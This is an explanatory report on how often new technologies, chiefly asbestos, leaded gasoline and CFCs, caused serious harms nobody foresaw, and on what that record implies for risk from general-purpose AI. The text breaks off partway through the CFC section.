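# How often new technologies have caused serious harms that nobody foresaw, and what this implies for general-purpose AI

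## What counts as a hazard that nobody foresaw?

A hazard is any property or use of a technology that can cause harm, whether or not it has yet done so. It is unforeseen if nobody had recognised it when people began to use the technology widely. Tests expose many hazards before a product goes on sale, but others surface years later, after millions of people have used the product or been exposed to it. Public health researchers and regulators have long studied these late discoveries, chiefly to learn whether somebody could have acted sooner. In the 2020s, writers on artificial intelligence have also cited them as evidence that general-purpose AI will probably cause harms that nobody foresees. General-purpose AI means AI systems that can do many kinds of task, including tasks their makers did not plan for.

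### The argument from past surprises

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), from the Center for AI Safety, gives the argument in its usual form. In explaining why accidents are hard to avoid, it says history is "replete with examples of substances or technologies initially thought safe", and lists lead in paint and gasoline, asbestos, radium, tobacco, thalidomide (a drug for morning sickness that caused birth defects), social media, and CFCs (refrigerant and aerosol gases that deplete the ozone layer). It also cites Heartbleed, a serious bug that went unnoticed for years in a widely used cryptographic library, and KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people do but had a flaw that let amateurs beat it. The paper concludes that other AI systems may have flaws that take years to find, and recommends expert testing and slow release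 so that flaws appear before a product reaches most of the population.

The AI Safety Atlas, an online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), borrowed the list. An earlier version of its chapter on the subject, CeSIA's *Risk Amplifiers*, names lead, CFCs, asbestos, tobacco and social media as things that people released "only to later discover that they were causing harm". Of these, the 2025 version, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), still treats only CFCs as an accident. It puts tobacco under "Indifference", along with the Ford Pinto, the painkiller OxyContin and Instagram, as a product whose makers learned of the harm and kept selling it. Lead and asbestos appear under neither heading. The textbook thus dropped or reclassified most of its examples between editions, which suggests that the list needs checking case by case.

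*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a newer version of the argument without the list. One section is a "catchall for unknown unknowns". Amodei expects AI to compress a century of scientific and economic progress into a decade, and warns that the resulting problems "may come at us fast". On his account, the surprise could come from AI's effects on a field such as biology, even if the AI has no defect. For example, people might gain the power to alter human intelligence before they know what that does to human stability. Amodei gives three such worries as examples and concedes that nobody can write a complete list of unknowns.

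Put together and spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Many earlier technologies did serious harm that nobody foresaw when wide use began.
2. Such cases were common among major technologies, not a handful of exceptions.
3. General-purpose AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter, or is more prone to surprises than they were.
4. So general-purpose AI will probably do serious harm of a kind that nobody has yet named.
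5. Some of that harm could be catastrophic.
6. So developers and governments should act now against hazards they cannot name, for instance by releasing AI systems slowly.

Hendrycks and colleagues assert the first premise outright and support the third with their software examples. Their only support for the second is the word "replete". The fifth needs separate support, because a record of serious harms does not by itself show that much larger ones are likely.

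### Base rates and reference classes

To measure how common surprises were, we need a base rate, which is how often something has happened among comparable past cases. A base rate gives a forecast its starting point. Suppose a family wants to know whether its new kitchen will be finished on time. If seven of the last ten kitchens on the street ran late, the family should start from a 70 percent chance of delay and adjust from there. Those ten kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the base rate. The hard part is choosing the reference class. If the family's builder finished eight of his last ten jobs on time, using those jobs instead would give a 20 percent chance of delay, and there is no formula for deciding which class to use.

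The AI writers' list has two weaknesses as a reference class. First, they picked the cases because harm occurred. The list therefore leaves out technologies that caused no such harm, and it can't be used to estimate how often harm occurs. Second, six of the seven entries that Hendrycks and colleagues name are substances. Only social media is software, and researchers have studied its harms for the shortest time.

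The 2026 essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* defends the chemical comparison well. Forever chemicals, or PFAS, are synthetic compounds found in raincoats, food packaging and drinking water. The essay argues that, as with PFAS, some AI harms will be acute and visible while others build up at low doses, and nobody will be able to say which individuals they hurt. But it also concedes that the set of chemicals is reasonably finite, whereas AI models keep multiplying and a small change can alter a model's safety. These differences make chemicals a worse guide to AI, and they are also a reason to expect more surprises from AI than from chemicals.

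### How large, and how fast

Almost every technology has hurt somebody in a way nobody expected, so a base rate that included every such harm would be near 100 percent and uninformative. This report therefore counts only serious harms, meaning at least 100,000 deaths worldwide or damage of comparable weight, such as widespread disability or ecological loss, even if few people die. It also defines two higher thresholds, both still short of human extinction. Catastrophic harm means at least 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, however slowly it builds up. A fast catastrophe is an event that kills at least 1 percent of the world's people within a decade, which today would be more than 80 million.

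These boundaries are conventions, and other writers set them differently. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10 percent of the world's population. Because they count everyone affected, mass unemployment could qualify without causing any deaths. They give the influenza pandemic of 1918, with 50 to 100 million deaths, as a historical example. The world population was around 1.8 billion at the time, so the pandemic killed roughly 3 to 6 percent of people, which also makes it a fast catastrophe by the definition above.

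The thresholds count only harm, but a technology can do serious harm and still be worth having. A base rate of harm therefore can't settle disputes about whether a technology is worth having. For example, a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes a passage which holds that a world with gasoline, refrigerants and medication is vastly better than one without them, despite their failures, but the reader disagrees about gasoline.

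The definition of catastrophic harm includes speed as well as size because societies can adapt to harm that builds up slowly. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year by the World Health Organization's count, so cars pass the line for catastrophic harm about every nine years. Societies absorb these deaths while they invent seat belts, rewrite traffic law and redesign junctions. The same number of deaths in a single month would overwhelm hospitals and governments and leave no time to learn from them. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) explains that engineers mostly make things safe by trying them, seeing what breaks and fixing it, but that the design has to be right the first time if an AI system's abilities jump suddenly.

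Slow harms are difficult to address because of latency, the time between exposure to a hazard and visible harm. A fast harm is obvious but leaves too little time to respond, while a slow one leaves years, though people may spend most of them not knowing that they need to respond. Latency also limits the slow release that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, which catches only the harms that show up before the release is complete. A slow release would probably have caught the harm from thalidomide, which occurred within a single pregnancy. But a rollout over three or four years would have made little difference for a cancer that takes thirty years to appear.

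### Four grades of foresight

"Nobody foresaw it" can describe very different states of knowledge. A four-step scale separates them by what people knew when the technology came into wide use.

- Grade A: the science of the day could not have shown the harm. When British mills took up coal-fired steam engines in the 1780s, no physicist knew that carbon dioxide traps heat.
- Grade B: the science of the day could have shown the harm, but nobody looked. The German firm Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 without testing it on pregnant animals, although some other drug companies already ran such tests.
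- Grade C: some people gave warning, and those in charge did not heed them. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, argued in 1925 that leaded gasoline was a public health hazard.
- Grade D: most people expected the harm and accepted it. By the 1920s, when Americans were buying cars in their millions, newspapers were already counting the road dead.

In the strict sense, only grades A and B are unforeseen. In a looser sense, people often include grade C, because the warning never reached the public or never changed anything. Much of the disagreement about past surprises comes from mixing the two senses. Hamilton's story shows that the distinction affects which remedy would work. Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024) tells it as a warning about AI, as Hendrycks and colleagues do with lead, but draws a different lesson, that the best solution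 is to listen to the critics before a harmful system becomes widespread. Listening would not have helped if lead was a true surprise, but if it was a grade C case, the knowledge already existed, and slow release and better testing would not have addressed the problem.

The European Environment Agency has the longest record of sorting cases in this way. Its two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013) contain 34 case studies. The preface to the first volume distinguishes uncertainty from ignorance, the lack of knowledge that led to "surprises" such as ozone holes and rare cancers. The second volume concludes that some of the earlier cases were real surprises, but that in others there was clear evidence, which governments and companies often ignored. The agency's definition of ignorance covers both grade A and grade B. Separating the two requires asking what people could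 have known with the tools they had, a question that follows "What is known?" in the Collaborative on Health and the Environment's slides for a discussion of the two volumes (CHE 2013).

It is hard to judge fairly whether anyone foresaw a past hazard, because we already know the outcome, and one accurate warning in the archive stands out more than the many that were wrong. *AI Accidents*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), observes that even Chernobyl and the Challenger disaster can look predictable in retrospect. Thalidomide is also a less clear-cut case than it seems, because rats tolerate the drug fairly well. A company that had tested it only on pregnant rats might have found no harm and sold it in good faith.

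If vague warnings such as "AI may have unexpected effects" counted, almost no harm from AI could be called unforeseen. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, and a list that long will mention nearly everything. A warning should get grade C only if it named the harm and described roughly how it would happen, in enough detail that a reader could have run a test or written a rule.

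Whether a hazard counts as unforeseen also depends on who knew about it. According to the essay on forever chemicals, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont noticed around 1961 that low doses of PFAS seemed to enlarge the livers of rats, and the company suppressed the evidence. The harm surprised the public because public researchers took decades to catch up. On the scale it is grade C from about 1961, since people who could have acted had the evidence and did not act on it.

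### Why foresight fails

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the standard account of why consequences go unforeseen in his 1936 essay "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". He was writing about social action in general, from economic policy to religious movements, and noted that an unanticipated consequence need not be bad. Three of the causes he identified apply directly to technology.

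Ignorance is the most obvious reason people fail to foresee a harm. Sometimes the knowledge does not exist, which is grade A. But Merton also pointed out that knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, and that people who must act today cannot study every possible effect first. Much of grade B is this second kind of ignorance, which can be reasonable if the search would have been long and the danger looked remote.

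Error is different, because the person has a false belief about the consequences. Merton thought the typical mistake was to assume that what worked before will work again when circumstances have changed. For example, a chemist who has handled a compound safely in the laboratory for years may assume it is safe to use in kitchens across the country.

Merton also described the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which people want the immediate result so much that they do not consider other consequences. This explains how a grade C case can happen among intelligent people who have the evidence. It also explains some grade B cases, since a firm that expects bad news has a motive not to run the test.

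Merton added two further causes, one of which complicates any count of past warnings. A public prediction can change people's behaviour in ways that stop it from coming true. His example was Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers, which encouraged the labour organising that helped to prevent that misery. Years later, a warning that people heeded may therefore look just like a warning about a harm that was never real.

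### The grade depends on the date

Coal is grade A only if the assessment starts in the 1780s. John Tyndall measured the heat-trapping effect of carbon dioxide in 1859, Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how much a doubling of the gas would warm the planet, and in 1965 scientific advisers warned the American president in writing about this warming. A country that built its first large coal plants in 1970 did so after scientists had warned of the same harm from the same mechanism.

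A DuPont chemist discovered Teflon, the best-known PFAS, in 1938, when nobody had any reason to suspect it was harmful. Non-stick pans reached American shops around 1960, about when the company's toxicologists began to worry. The hazard therefore counts as a surprise if we date the case from Teflon's invention, but if we date it from wide use, the case is close to a cover-up.

The European Environment Agency classifies hazards by how much people knew about them in a given period. It treats CFCs as a case of ignorance before 1974. It lists antibiotics in animal feed under uncertainty from 1969, because scientists knew that resistance could follow but not how likely it was. Asbestos appears under ignorance and, from 1965, under known risk.

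The start of wide use is the most sensible date for a base rate, because a warning then could still have spared most people. But that date is imprecise, and moving it by ten years can change the answer. A grade based on it also leaves out how much of the damage came later, once evidence of the harm was available. A technology may deserve grade A at the start and still do nine-tenths of its damage after that evidence appears, in which case surprise accounts for only the remaining tenth.

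November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public, is the obvious starting date for the hazards of general-purpose AI, except those that first appear with later models. Developers replace their models every few months, and a hazard introduced by a 2026 model needs its own date.

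## What was known about asbestos and leaded gasoline, and when?

The harms of asbestos and leaded gasoline were not a complete surprise, although both appear on most lists of technologies whose harms were unforeseen. A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers, and a chemist warned the American government about leaded gasoline in 1922, months before it went on sale. In both cases, the early warnings covered only some of the harms, and the rest did more damage.

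### Asbestos dust, 1879 to 1931

Asbestos is a group of silicate minerals made of strong, flexible fibres that resist heat. People in Finland were strengthening pottery with it about 4,500 years ago, according to Slavin (2006), *Mineral dusts are dangerous*. Industrial use grew quickly after 1879, when miners began digging white asbestos, or chrysotile, at Thetford in Canada. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume, count more than 100 asbestos products within twenty years. Asbestos met a real need for fire protection. Theatre fires killed an estimated 2,216 people in the 1870s and 1880s, and one writer claimed in 1919 that asbestos would have saved 95 percent of them.

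The first warning about asbestos came from Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors. In her report for 1898 she listed asbestos work among four dusty trades with an "easily demonstrated danger to the health of workers". A medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, glass-like particles, and Deane reported that it was harmful wherever it hung in workroom air. She wrote that convincing proof would require comparative death statistics, which she had neither the time nor the opportunity to gather. Nobody in government refuted her report or followed it up.

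In 1899 Montague Murray, a doctor at Charing Cross Hospital in London, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with diseased lungs. The man said he was the only survivor of the ten people working in the carding room when he started there. Murray described the case to a government inquiry into industrial disease in 1906, but added that he had heard factories were now doing more to control dust. Nobody checked the nine deaths, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work and proposed equipment to capture the dust.

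British officials took up the question again in 1912 and 1917, and each time found too little evidence to take further action. But by 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

Firm evidence came in 1930, when two British inspectors, E. R. A. Merewether and C. W. Price, published the first health study of asbestos workers. They examined 363 people and found asbestosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs, in about a quarter of them. The rate rose from zero among those with less than four years in the job to 66 percent among those with twenty years or more. These figures were probably low, because the study left out anyone who had already quit because of ill health. The government responded in 1931 with the world's first asbestos regulations, which covered dust control, medical checks and compensation. They applied only to parts of the manufacturing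 process, so they did not protect the men who cut and fitted the finished insulation. Inspectors rarely enforced them, bringing only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

### The cancers

Deane, Murray and Merewether all wrote about damaged lungs, not cancer. Reports of lung cancer in asbestos workers began to appear in the 1930s. German authorities accepted the link in 1938 and began compensating victims in 1943, but British authorities did not. In 1953 the manufacturer Turner Brothers asked Richard Doll, an epidemiologist known for his work on smoking, to study its workers in Rochdale. He found that those exposed for twenty years or more had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. The directors tried to suppress the result, but Doll published it in 1955.

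Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, usually kills within a year and is normally so rare that a few cases in one district stand out. In 1955 Sleggs, a doctor in a South African mining area, noticed such a cluster and sent samples to a pathologist, J. C. Wagner. They traced the histories of 47 patients by talking to families and colleagues, and found asbestos exposure in all but two. Some patients' only exposure was playing on the waste dumps as children. The findings, which Wagner and his colleagues published in 1960, implied that a few months of exposure could be enough to cause mesothelioma, whereas asbestosis and lung cancer usually took ten years or more. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, largely because Irving Selikoff in New York and Muriel Newhouse in London had confirmed the link from union and hospital records. Selikoff turned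 to the unions after a company refused to let him see its files.

### How the fibres kill, and why the toll stayed hidden

A strand of asbestos as thick as a human hair is a bundle of about two million finer fibrils, which come loose when somebody saws or rubs it. Fibres thinner than about 3 microns can travel deep into the lungs. Cells called macrophages normally swallow and remove dust there, but a long fibre doesn't fit inside one, and the body can't readily dissolve it. The macrophages leak inflammatory chemicals around the fibre for years. The inflammation scars the lung, which is asbestosis, and damages the DNA of nearby cells, some of which eventually turn cancerous. Fibres that reach the lining of the chest can cause mesothelioma. Scientists still argue about exactly how asbestos causes disease and how much more dangerous the blue and brown types are than white, but by 1986 the World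 Health Organization's cancer agency had concluded that all three cause cancer.

Lung cancer typically appears 20 to 25 years after first exposure to asbestos, and mesothelioma after about 40. British deaths from mesothelioma therefore trail British asbestos imports by 50 to 60 years. The delay also let factory managers argue that current patients had breathed the thick dust of decades ago, and that conditions were now much better and probably safe. Nobody could refute this without waiting another 20 to 40 years, by which time dust levels would have fallen again and managers could repeat the claim. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Murray's remark in 1906 was an early example, and researchers were still making the same case for the Rochdale factory at a conference in 1964.

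Surviving workers also made asbestos seem safer than it was. Deane observed in 1898 that every unhealthy trade has a few old hands who seem to thrive on it. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers pointed to the retired colleagues who still came to the annual pensioners' party, which left out those who had died.

Smoking made the link between asbestos and lung cancer even harder to see. Cigarettes were driving up lung cancer rates everywhere, so doctors could easily blame smoking when an asbestos worker who smoked was dying of the disease. In later studies, asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by five, smoking alone by ten, and both together by more than fifty.

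### Bans and the present toll

World asbestos production peaked at nearly 5 million tonnes a year in the late 1970s, about eighty years after Deane's report. Britain tightened its rules in 1969, but officials set the new dust limit without considering cancer. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later told a government committee that one worker in ten would still get asbestosis at that level. New use ended only when countries banned asbestos, as France did in 1997 and Britain in 1999. The European Union gave its members until 2005 to do the same. Canada, then a major exporter, challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization and lost.

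The United States took much longer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most uses in 1989, but the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the ban two years later. According to *Asbestos ban under fire* (2025), a post by the compensation lawyer Jon Gelman, the court objected that the EPA had not chosen the least burdensome option, as the law then required. Congress dropped that requirement in 2016. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only raw asbestos known to enter the country, with phase-out periods of months to years. It began to reconsider the rule in 2025 but ended the reconsideration that July.

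Several groups challenged the rule in court in 2024. The chemical industry argued that the ban went too far, while a union and several public health groups argued that it did not go far enough. In November 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, an opinion by Judge Engelhardt (2026). None of the challengers had shown that they had standing to sue, so the court never considered whether the ban was lawful. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls the rule the first asbestos ban under the federal chemicals law to survive an appeal. It does not cover the asbestos already in homes and schools.

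The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide to asbestos exposure at work. A National Law Review article on a campaign group's objections to delay gives an estimate of about 40,000 for the United States. Both numbers depend on modelling. Mesothelioma deaths can nearly always be attributed to asbestos, but doctors can't tell a lung cancer caused by asbestos from any other, so researchers have to estimate how many there are. Even if the worldwide figure were double the true number, asbestos would reach the threshold for serious harm every year. Mines still produce more than a million tonnes of asbestos a year, and most deaths from this year's production will come after 2045 because the diseases take decades to develop.

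### Leaded gasoline, 1921 to 1926

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, who worked for General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped gasoline from igniting too early in the engine, a fault called knock, which made more powerful engines practical. Alcohol also prevented knock. Two months earlier Midgley had driven from Dayton to Indianapolis on a blend with 30 percent alcohol and praised it to a meeting of engineers. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee's chapter on lead in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, argues that alcohol lost because it promised much less profit. By 1925 Midgley and his boss, Charles Kettering, were denying that any alternative to lead existed.

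Nobody doubted that lead was poisonous. Physicians had described its effects since antiquity, and in 1914 American doctors reported the death of a child who had chewed the paint on his crib. The dispute was about whether car exhaust would expose the public to enough lead to cause harm. In 1922 Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor who knew of wartime research on tetraethyl lead as a weapon, told the US Public Health Service that it would be a "serious menace to the public health". He expected lead oxide dust to hang close to the ground on busy streets. The Surgeon General then asked the chairman of General Motors whether the company had considered this danger, since small daily doses of lead build up in the body. Midgley replied that the company had considered it seriously, although it had no experimental data, and that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect. Sales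 of leaded gasoline began in February 1923.

In October 1924 workers at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey, which made tetraethyl lead, began to hallucinate. Five died within days, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. At least six more had already died at a DuPont plant and at the General Motors laboratory in Dayton. Officials in New York banned leaded gasoline, but the US Bureau of Mines quickly released an animal study that found no danger to the public. General Motors had paid for the research, and Ethyl, the company that sold the additive, had the right to approve drafts. Cecil Drinker, the editor of an industrial health journal, and David Edsall, the dean of Harvard Medical School, objected that the researchers had used too few animals for too short a time.

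The Surgeon General called a conference on leaded gasoline in Washington in May 1925. Industry representatives argued that innovation always carries risks, that the dead workers had been careless, and that nobody had shown any harm to the public. The president of Ethyl later called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Alice Hamilton accepted that a factory might control the dust, but asked "how can you control the whole country?" Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline "before the public and the government awakens to the situation".

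Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, sided with the industry. He argued that if the fuel were dangerous, 27 months of sales would already have produced some poisonings. Few people knew that he was also a paid consultant to Ethyl. A week earlier, he had written privately that he agreed with a government scientist who wanted to keep lead away from the public. But he feared that progress could not continue under such restrictions.

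The conference lasted less than seven hours. Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage workers and factory hands. In 1926 the committee reported that there were "no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline" for the time being, but that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and the research "must not be allowed to lapse". The Public Health Service never did the follow-up research. For the next forty years, Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the research on tetraethyl lead. By the mid-1930s the additive was in at least 70 percent of American gasoline, and in 1936 the Federal Trade Commission forbade competitors from calling it dangerous.

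### Kehoe, Patterson and Needleman

The leading researcher in those decades was Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist whose Cincinnati laboratory began with a gift from Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors. He defended leaded gasoline by arguing that everyone absorbs some lead, because it occurs naturally in soil and food, and that the body excretes it about as fast as it comes in. He concluded that poisoning occurs only above a threshold, which he put at about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dl), and that ordinary people were far below it. He held that anyone who wanted restrictions should first identify a member of the public whom leaded gasoline had poisoned.

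Kehoe argued that lead in the body was natural because he found it in people he took to be unexposed. He first found it in the excreta of men at the Dayton plant who did not handle the additive. When critics replied that everybody in the plant was breathing the fumes, he accepted the point and went to a remote farming village in Mexico. The villagers' excreta also contained lead, but so did their food and utensils, so they weren't unexposed either.

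Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had used lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth, challenged this reasoning in 1965, arguing that Kehoe had mistaken typical lead levels for natural ones. Patterson had needed an extremely clean laboratory to measure tiny amounts of lead in rocks, and while building one he discovered how much industrial lead there was everywhere else. He calculated how much lead people would take in from uncontaminated soil, water and food, and concluded that Americans carried roughly a hundred times the natural amount. Later researchers found an even wider gap. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* gives an estimate of 0.016 µg/dl for blood lead levels before industry. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) presents the two men as representatives of the public health and industrial outlooks.

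Patterson had shown that lead contaminated the environment, but not that this contamination injured people. In the early 1970s most doctors still associated childhood lead poisoning with flaking paint, and with convulsions and anaemia at blood lead levels of 60 to 80 µg/dl or more. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, some public health specialists worried that a campaign against gasoline would divert money and attention from paint.

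In 1979, Herbert Needleman published a study of lead exposure in children who had no symptoms of poisoning. He collected baby teeth, which store a record of past exposure, from schoolchildren in two Massachusetts towns, and compared 58 children with high lead levels to 100 with low levels. The high-lead group scored about four and a half points lower on IQ tests, and their teachers, who did not know the results, rated their classroom behaviour as worse. The review *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* identifies this study as the first convincing evidence of IQ loss at such levels. Researchers have since found no threshold below which lead is harmless, and each microgram seems to do more damage at low exposures than at high ones.

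Regulators had begun to act before Needleman published, partly because lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters, which American carmakers started fitting in the mid-1970s to reduce smog. The EPA also ordered cuts on health grounds because, as the Oxford Lead Symposium explains, it feared that somebody would invent a converter without platinum. The industry sued and lost. Japan had regulated even earlier. The United States cut the lead content by about 90 percent in 1985–86 and banned leaded fuel for road vehicles from 1996. Most of Europe had stopped selling it by 2000, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. Small piston aircraft still burn it, as *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* documents.

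### What the lead did, and how much of it came from gasoline

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates how much lead exposure lowered Americans' IQ. It uses blood tests of 11,616 young children from national surveys between 1976 and 2016. No comparable surveys exist for earlier years, so it estimates blood lead levels back to 1940 from gasoline sales, based on how the two were related from 1976 to 1993. It then applies a published estimate of IQ loss at each blood lead level, drawn from children in several countries, to all Americans alive in 2015.

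The total loss was 824 million IQ points, or an average of 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, at 5.9 points each. Their childhood lead levels are estimates, because nobody tested a national sample of them as small children. The total includes lead from all sources, although gasoline was the largest for most of the period.

In a 2023 paper in *The Lancet Planetary Health*, Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana estimated that lead killed about 5.5 million adults in 2019, with a range of 2.3 to 8.3 million, and that children under five lost 765 million IQ points. They combined estimates of blood lead in each country with epidemiological evidence of how lead affects children's IQ and deaths from heart disease and stroke. The Global Burden of Disease study, the standard reference, had put deaths that year at around 850,000 to 900,000. According to the Ohio radio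 station WYSO (2023), the lower figure counts deaths that lead causes by raising blood pressure, which Larsen and Sánchez-Triana consider a small part of its effect on the heart. The standard estimate has since risen to about 1.5 million deaths for 2021.

Neither team separated gasoline from other sources, but there is some evidence of its share from when it was still on sale. In the late 1970s European scientists arranged for filling stations around Turin to sell gasoline containing lead with an unusual isotope ratio, then looked for that ratio in people's blood. About a quarter of the lead in the blood of adults in the city came from gasoline. American data point to a larger share. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead added to gasoline fell by about half, and average blood lead fell by 37 percent. If nothing else had changed, gasoline would have supplied around 70 percent of the lead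 in people's blood, but food companies were also starting to remove lead solder from cans, so the true share was probably lower. In Shanghai the proportion of children with blood lead above 10 µg/dl fell from 57.8 to 25.7 percent in the first year of the phase-out, according to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*.

Gasoline's share of today's lead deaths is much less certain. Ericson et al. (2021) found that blood lead in poorer countries remains well above that in rich ones despite the phase-outs. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in global burden of diseases attributable to lead exposure*, estimated that lead deaths rose from 0.53 million in 1990 to 0.90 million in 2019, even as many countries gave up leaded fuel. Growing and ageing populations explain some of the increase. Larsen told AFP (2023) that researchers are "still a little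 in the dark" about how much each source contributes. The campaign group Pure Earth tested 5,000 consumer goods and foods in 25 developing countries and found high rates of contamination in metal pots, ceramics, paint, cosmetics and toys. But many older adults still carry lead from gasoline in their bones. Even if gasoline caused only a tenth of the 850,000 annual deaths in the lowest estimate, it would reach the threshold for serious harm in about 14 months.

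### Grading the two cases

Each case needs more than one grade, because people learned about different harms at different times. The earlier date in each row is roughly when wide use began.

| Harm | Early grade | Later grade |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | B (1890) | C (1950) |
| Mesothelioma | A (1890) | B (1950) |
| Slow lead poisoning from exhaust | C (1925) | C (1980) |
| IQ loss without symptoms | B (1925) | C (1980) |

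In 1890 doctors already knew that dust destroyed the lungs of miners and knife grinders, so they had reason to examine asbestos workers too. Nobody could have found mesothelioma then, because the industry was 11 years old and the disease takes about 40 years to appear. Newhouse later searched the London Hospital's pathology records from 1917 onwards and found 76 cases, and more than half of the patients had either worked with asbestos or lived with somebody who did. The evidence was already on file by 1950, so a researcher could have made much the same search fifteen years earlier.

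For lead, Clark and Henderson named the harm and how it would reach people, which is enough for grade C. They did not predict that children who seemed well would lose IQ points. Haven Emerson of Columbia University came closest when he told the 1925 conference that deaths were a poor measure and that somebody should look for mental disability among the survivors. Psychologists already had intelligence tests, so the IQ loss gets a B in the table. An A is defensible, since few medical researchers of the time could have handled the statistics. If each case gets only one grade, asbestos goes from B to C, and leaded gasoline is a C throughout.

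### Were the warnings ignored?

The European Environment Agency says that most of its case studies are "false negatives", in which early warnings led to no preventive action, and that false alarms are few by comparison. However, the preface to its 2001 report says asbestos took people "by surprise", then a paragraph later dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898. Both statements are right if the surprise was cancer and the warning was about dust disease.

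Leaded gasoline fits the agency's thesis well. The warnings were early, specific and public, a workable alternative existed, and almost all the exposure came afterwards. Asbestos fits it less well. The economist John Kay writes that the tragedy was not fundamentally anyone's fault and calls it "a cruel trick that nature played on us". That is reasonable for mesothelioma before 1960, but not after the mid-1960s. A Dutch study estimated that a ban in 1965, when experts had accepted the evidence, instead of in 1993, would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected in the Netherlands between 1969 and 2030. On those figures, the delay in banning asbestos accounts for about two-thirds of the deaths, and surprise for the rest.

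Gee and Greenberg also argue, in reply to Kay, that if governments had controlled the dust to prevent asbestosis, they would have reduced the cancers that nobody yet knew about. This is probably true, but only up to a point, because a few months of exposure can cause mesothelioma. The rules would also have had to cover the builders and insulators whom the 1931 regulations left out.

The word "ignored" is also a little unfair to the officials. The British factory department looked into asbestos in 1912 and again in 1917, and the American government held a conference on leaded gasoline and appointed a committee. Their mistake was to check briefly for a harm that develops slowly and then treat the result as conclusive. A seven-month study of 252 men could not have revealed a disease that takes decades to develop, as the committee itself recognised. Listening to Henderson and Hamilton in 1925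 would have helped, and so would a well-funded survey repeated every five years.

People close to the events often wrote the agency's accounts of them. Gee had advised unions on asbestos, and Needleman, whose study of teeth changed the argument about lead, co-wrote the lead chapter. Their dates are easy to check because the inspectors' reports and the proceedings of the 1925 conference are public. It is harder to verify their view that officials already knew enough to act on asbestos in 1898 and on leaded gasoline in 1925. The view is more convincing for leaded gasoline, because the Surgeon General knew of the objections and the fuel was already off the market.

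## How did CFCs and nuclear weapons come to have global effects that nobody had looked for?

Asbestos and lead harmed people through dust and fumes, which doctors had long known could injure the body. CFCs and nuclear weapons, by contrast, can do harm through the upper atmosphere, by mechanisms that nobody had described when the technologies spread. Chemists worked out in 1974 how CFCs destroy ozone, more than forty years after the first ones went on sale. Nobody showed until 1982 that smoke from burning cities could darken and cool the planet after a nuclear war, and by then the world had more than 50,000 warheads. These are the best examples of true surprise, although some of the surprise was avoidable in both cases.

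### A refrigerant chosen for safety

Refrigerators in the 1920s leaked the toxic gases they used as coolants, which were ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride. Doctors in Chicago reported ten deaths from methyl chloride in 1929. In 1928, Charles Kettering of General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, asked Thomas Midgley, who had put lead into gasoline, to find something safer. Midgley's team searched the periodic table for elements that form gases with low toxicity and flammability, and settled on compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Their first choice was dichlorodifluoromethane, or CFC-12, which the makers sold as Freon.

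Midgley's team tested the gas on animals. A guinea pig breathed the first batch and was unharmed. The second batch killed the next animal because an impure ingredient had produced phosgene, a poisonous gas. Midgley later wondered whether they would have given up if they had tested that batch first. The US Bureau of Mines also exposed dogs, monkeys and guinea pigs to high concentrations of pure CFC-12 for weeks and found little wrong with them. In 1930 Midgley inhaled the gas in front of an audience of chemists and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable.

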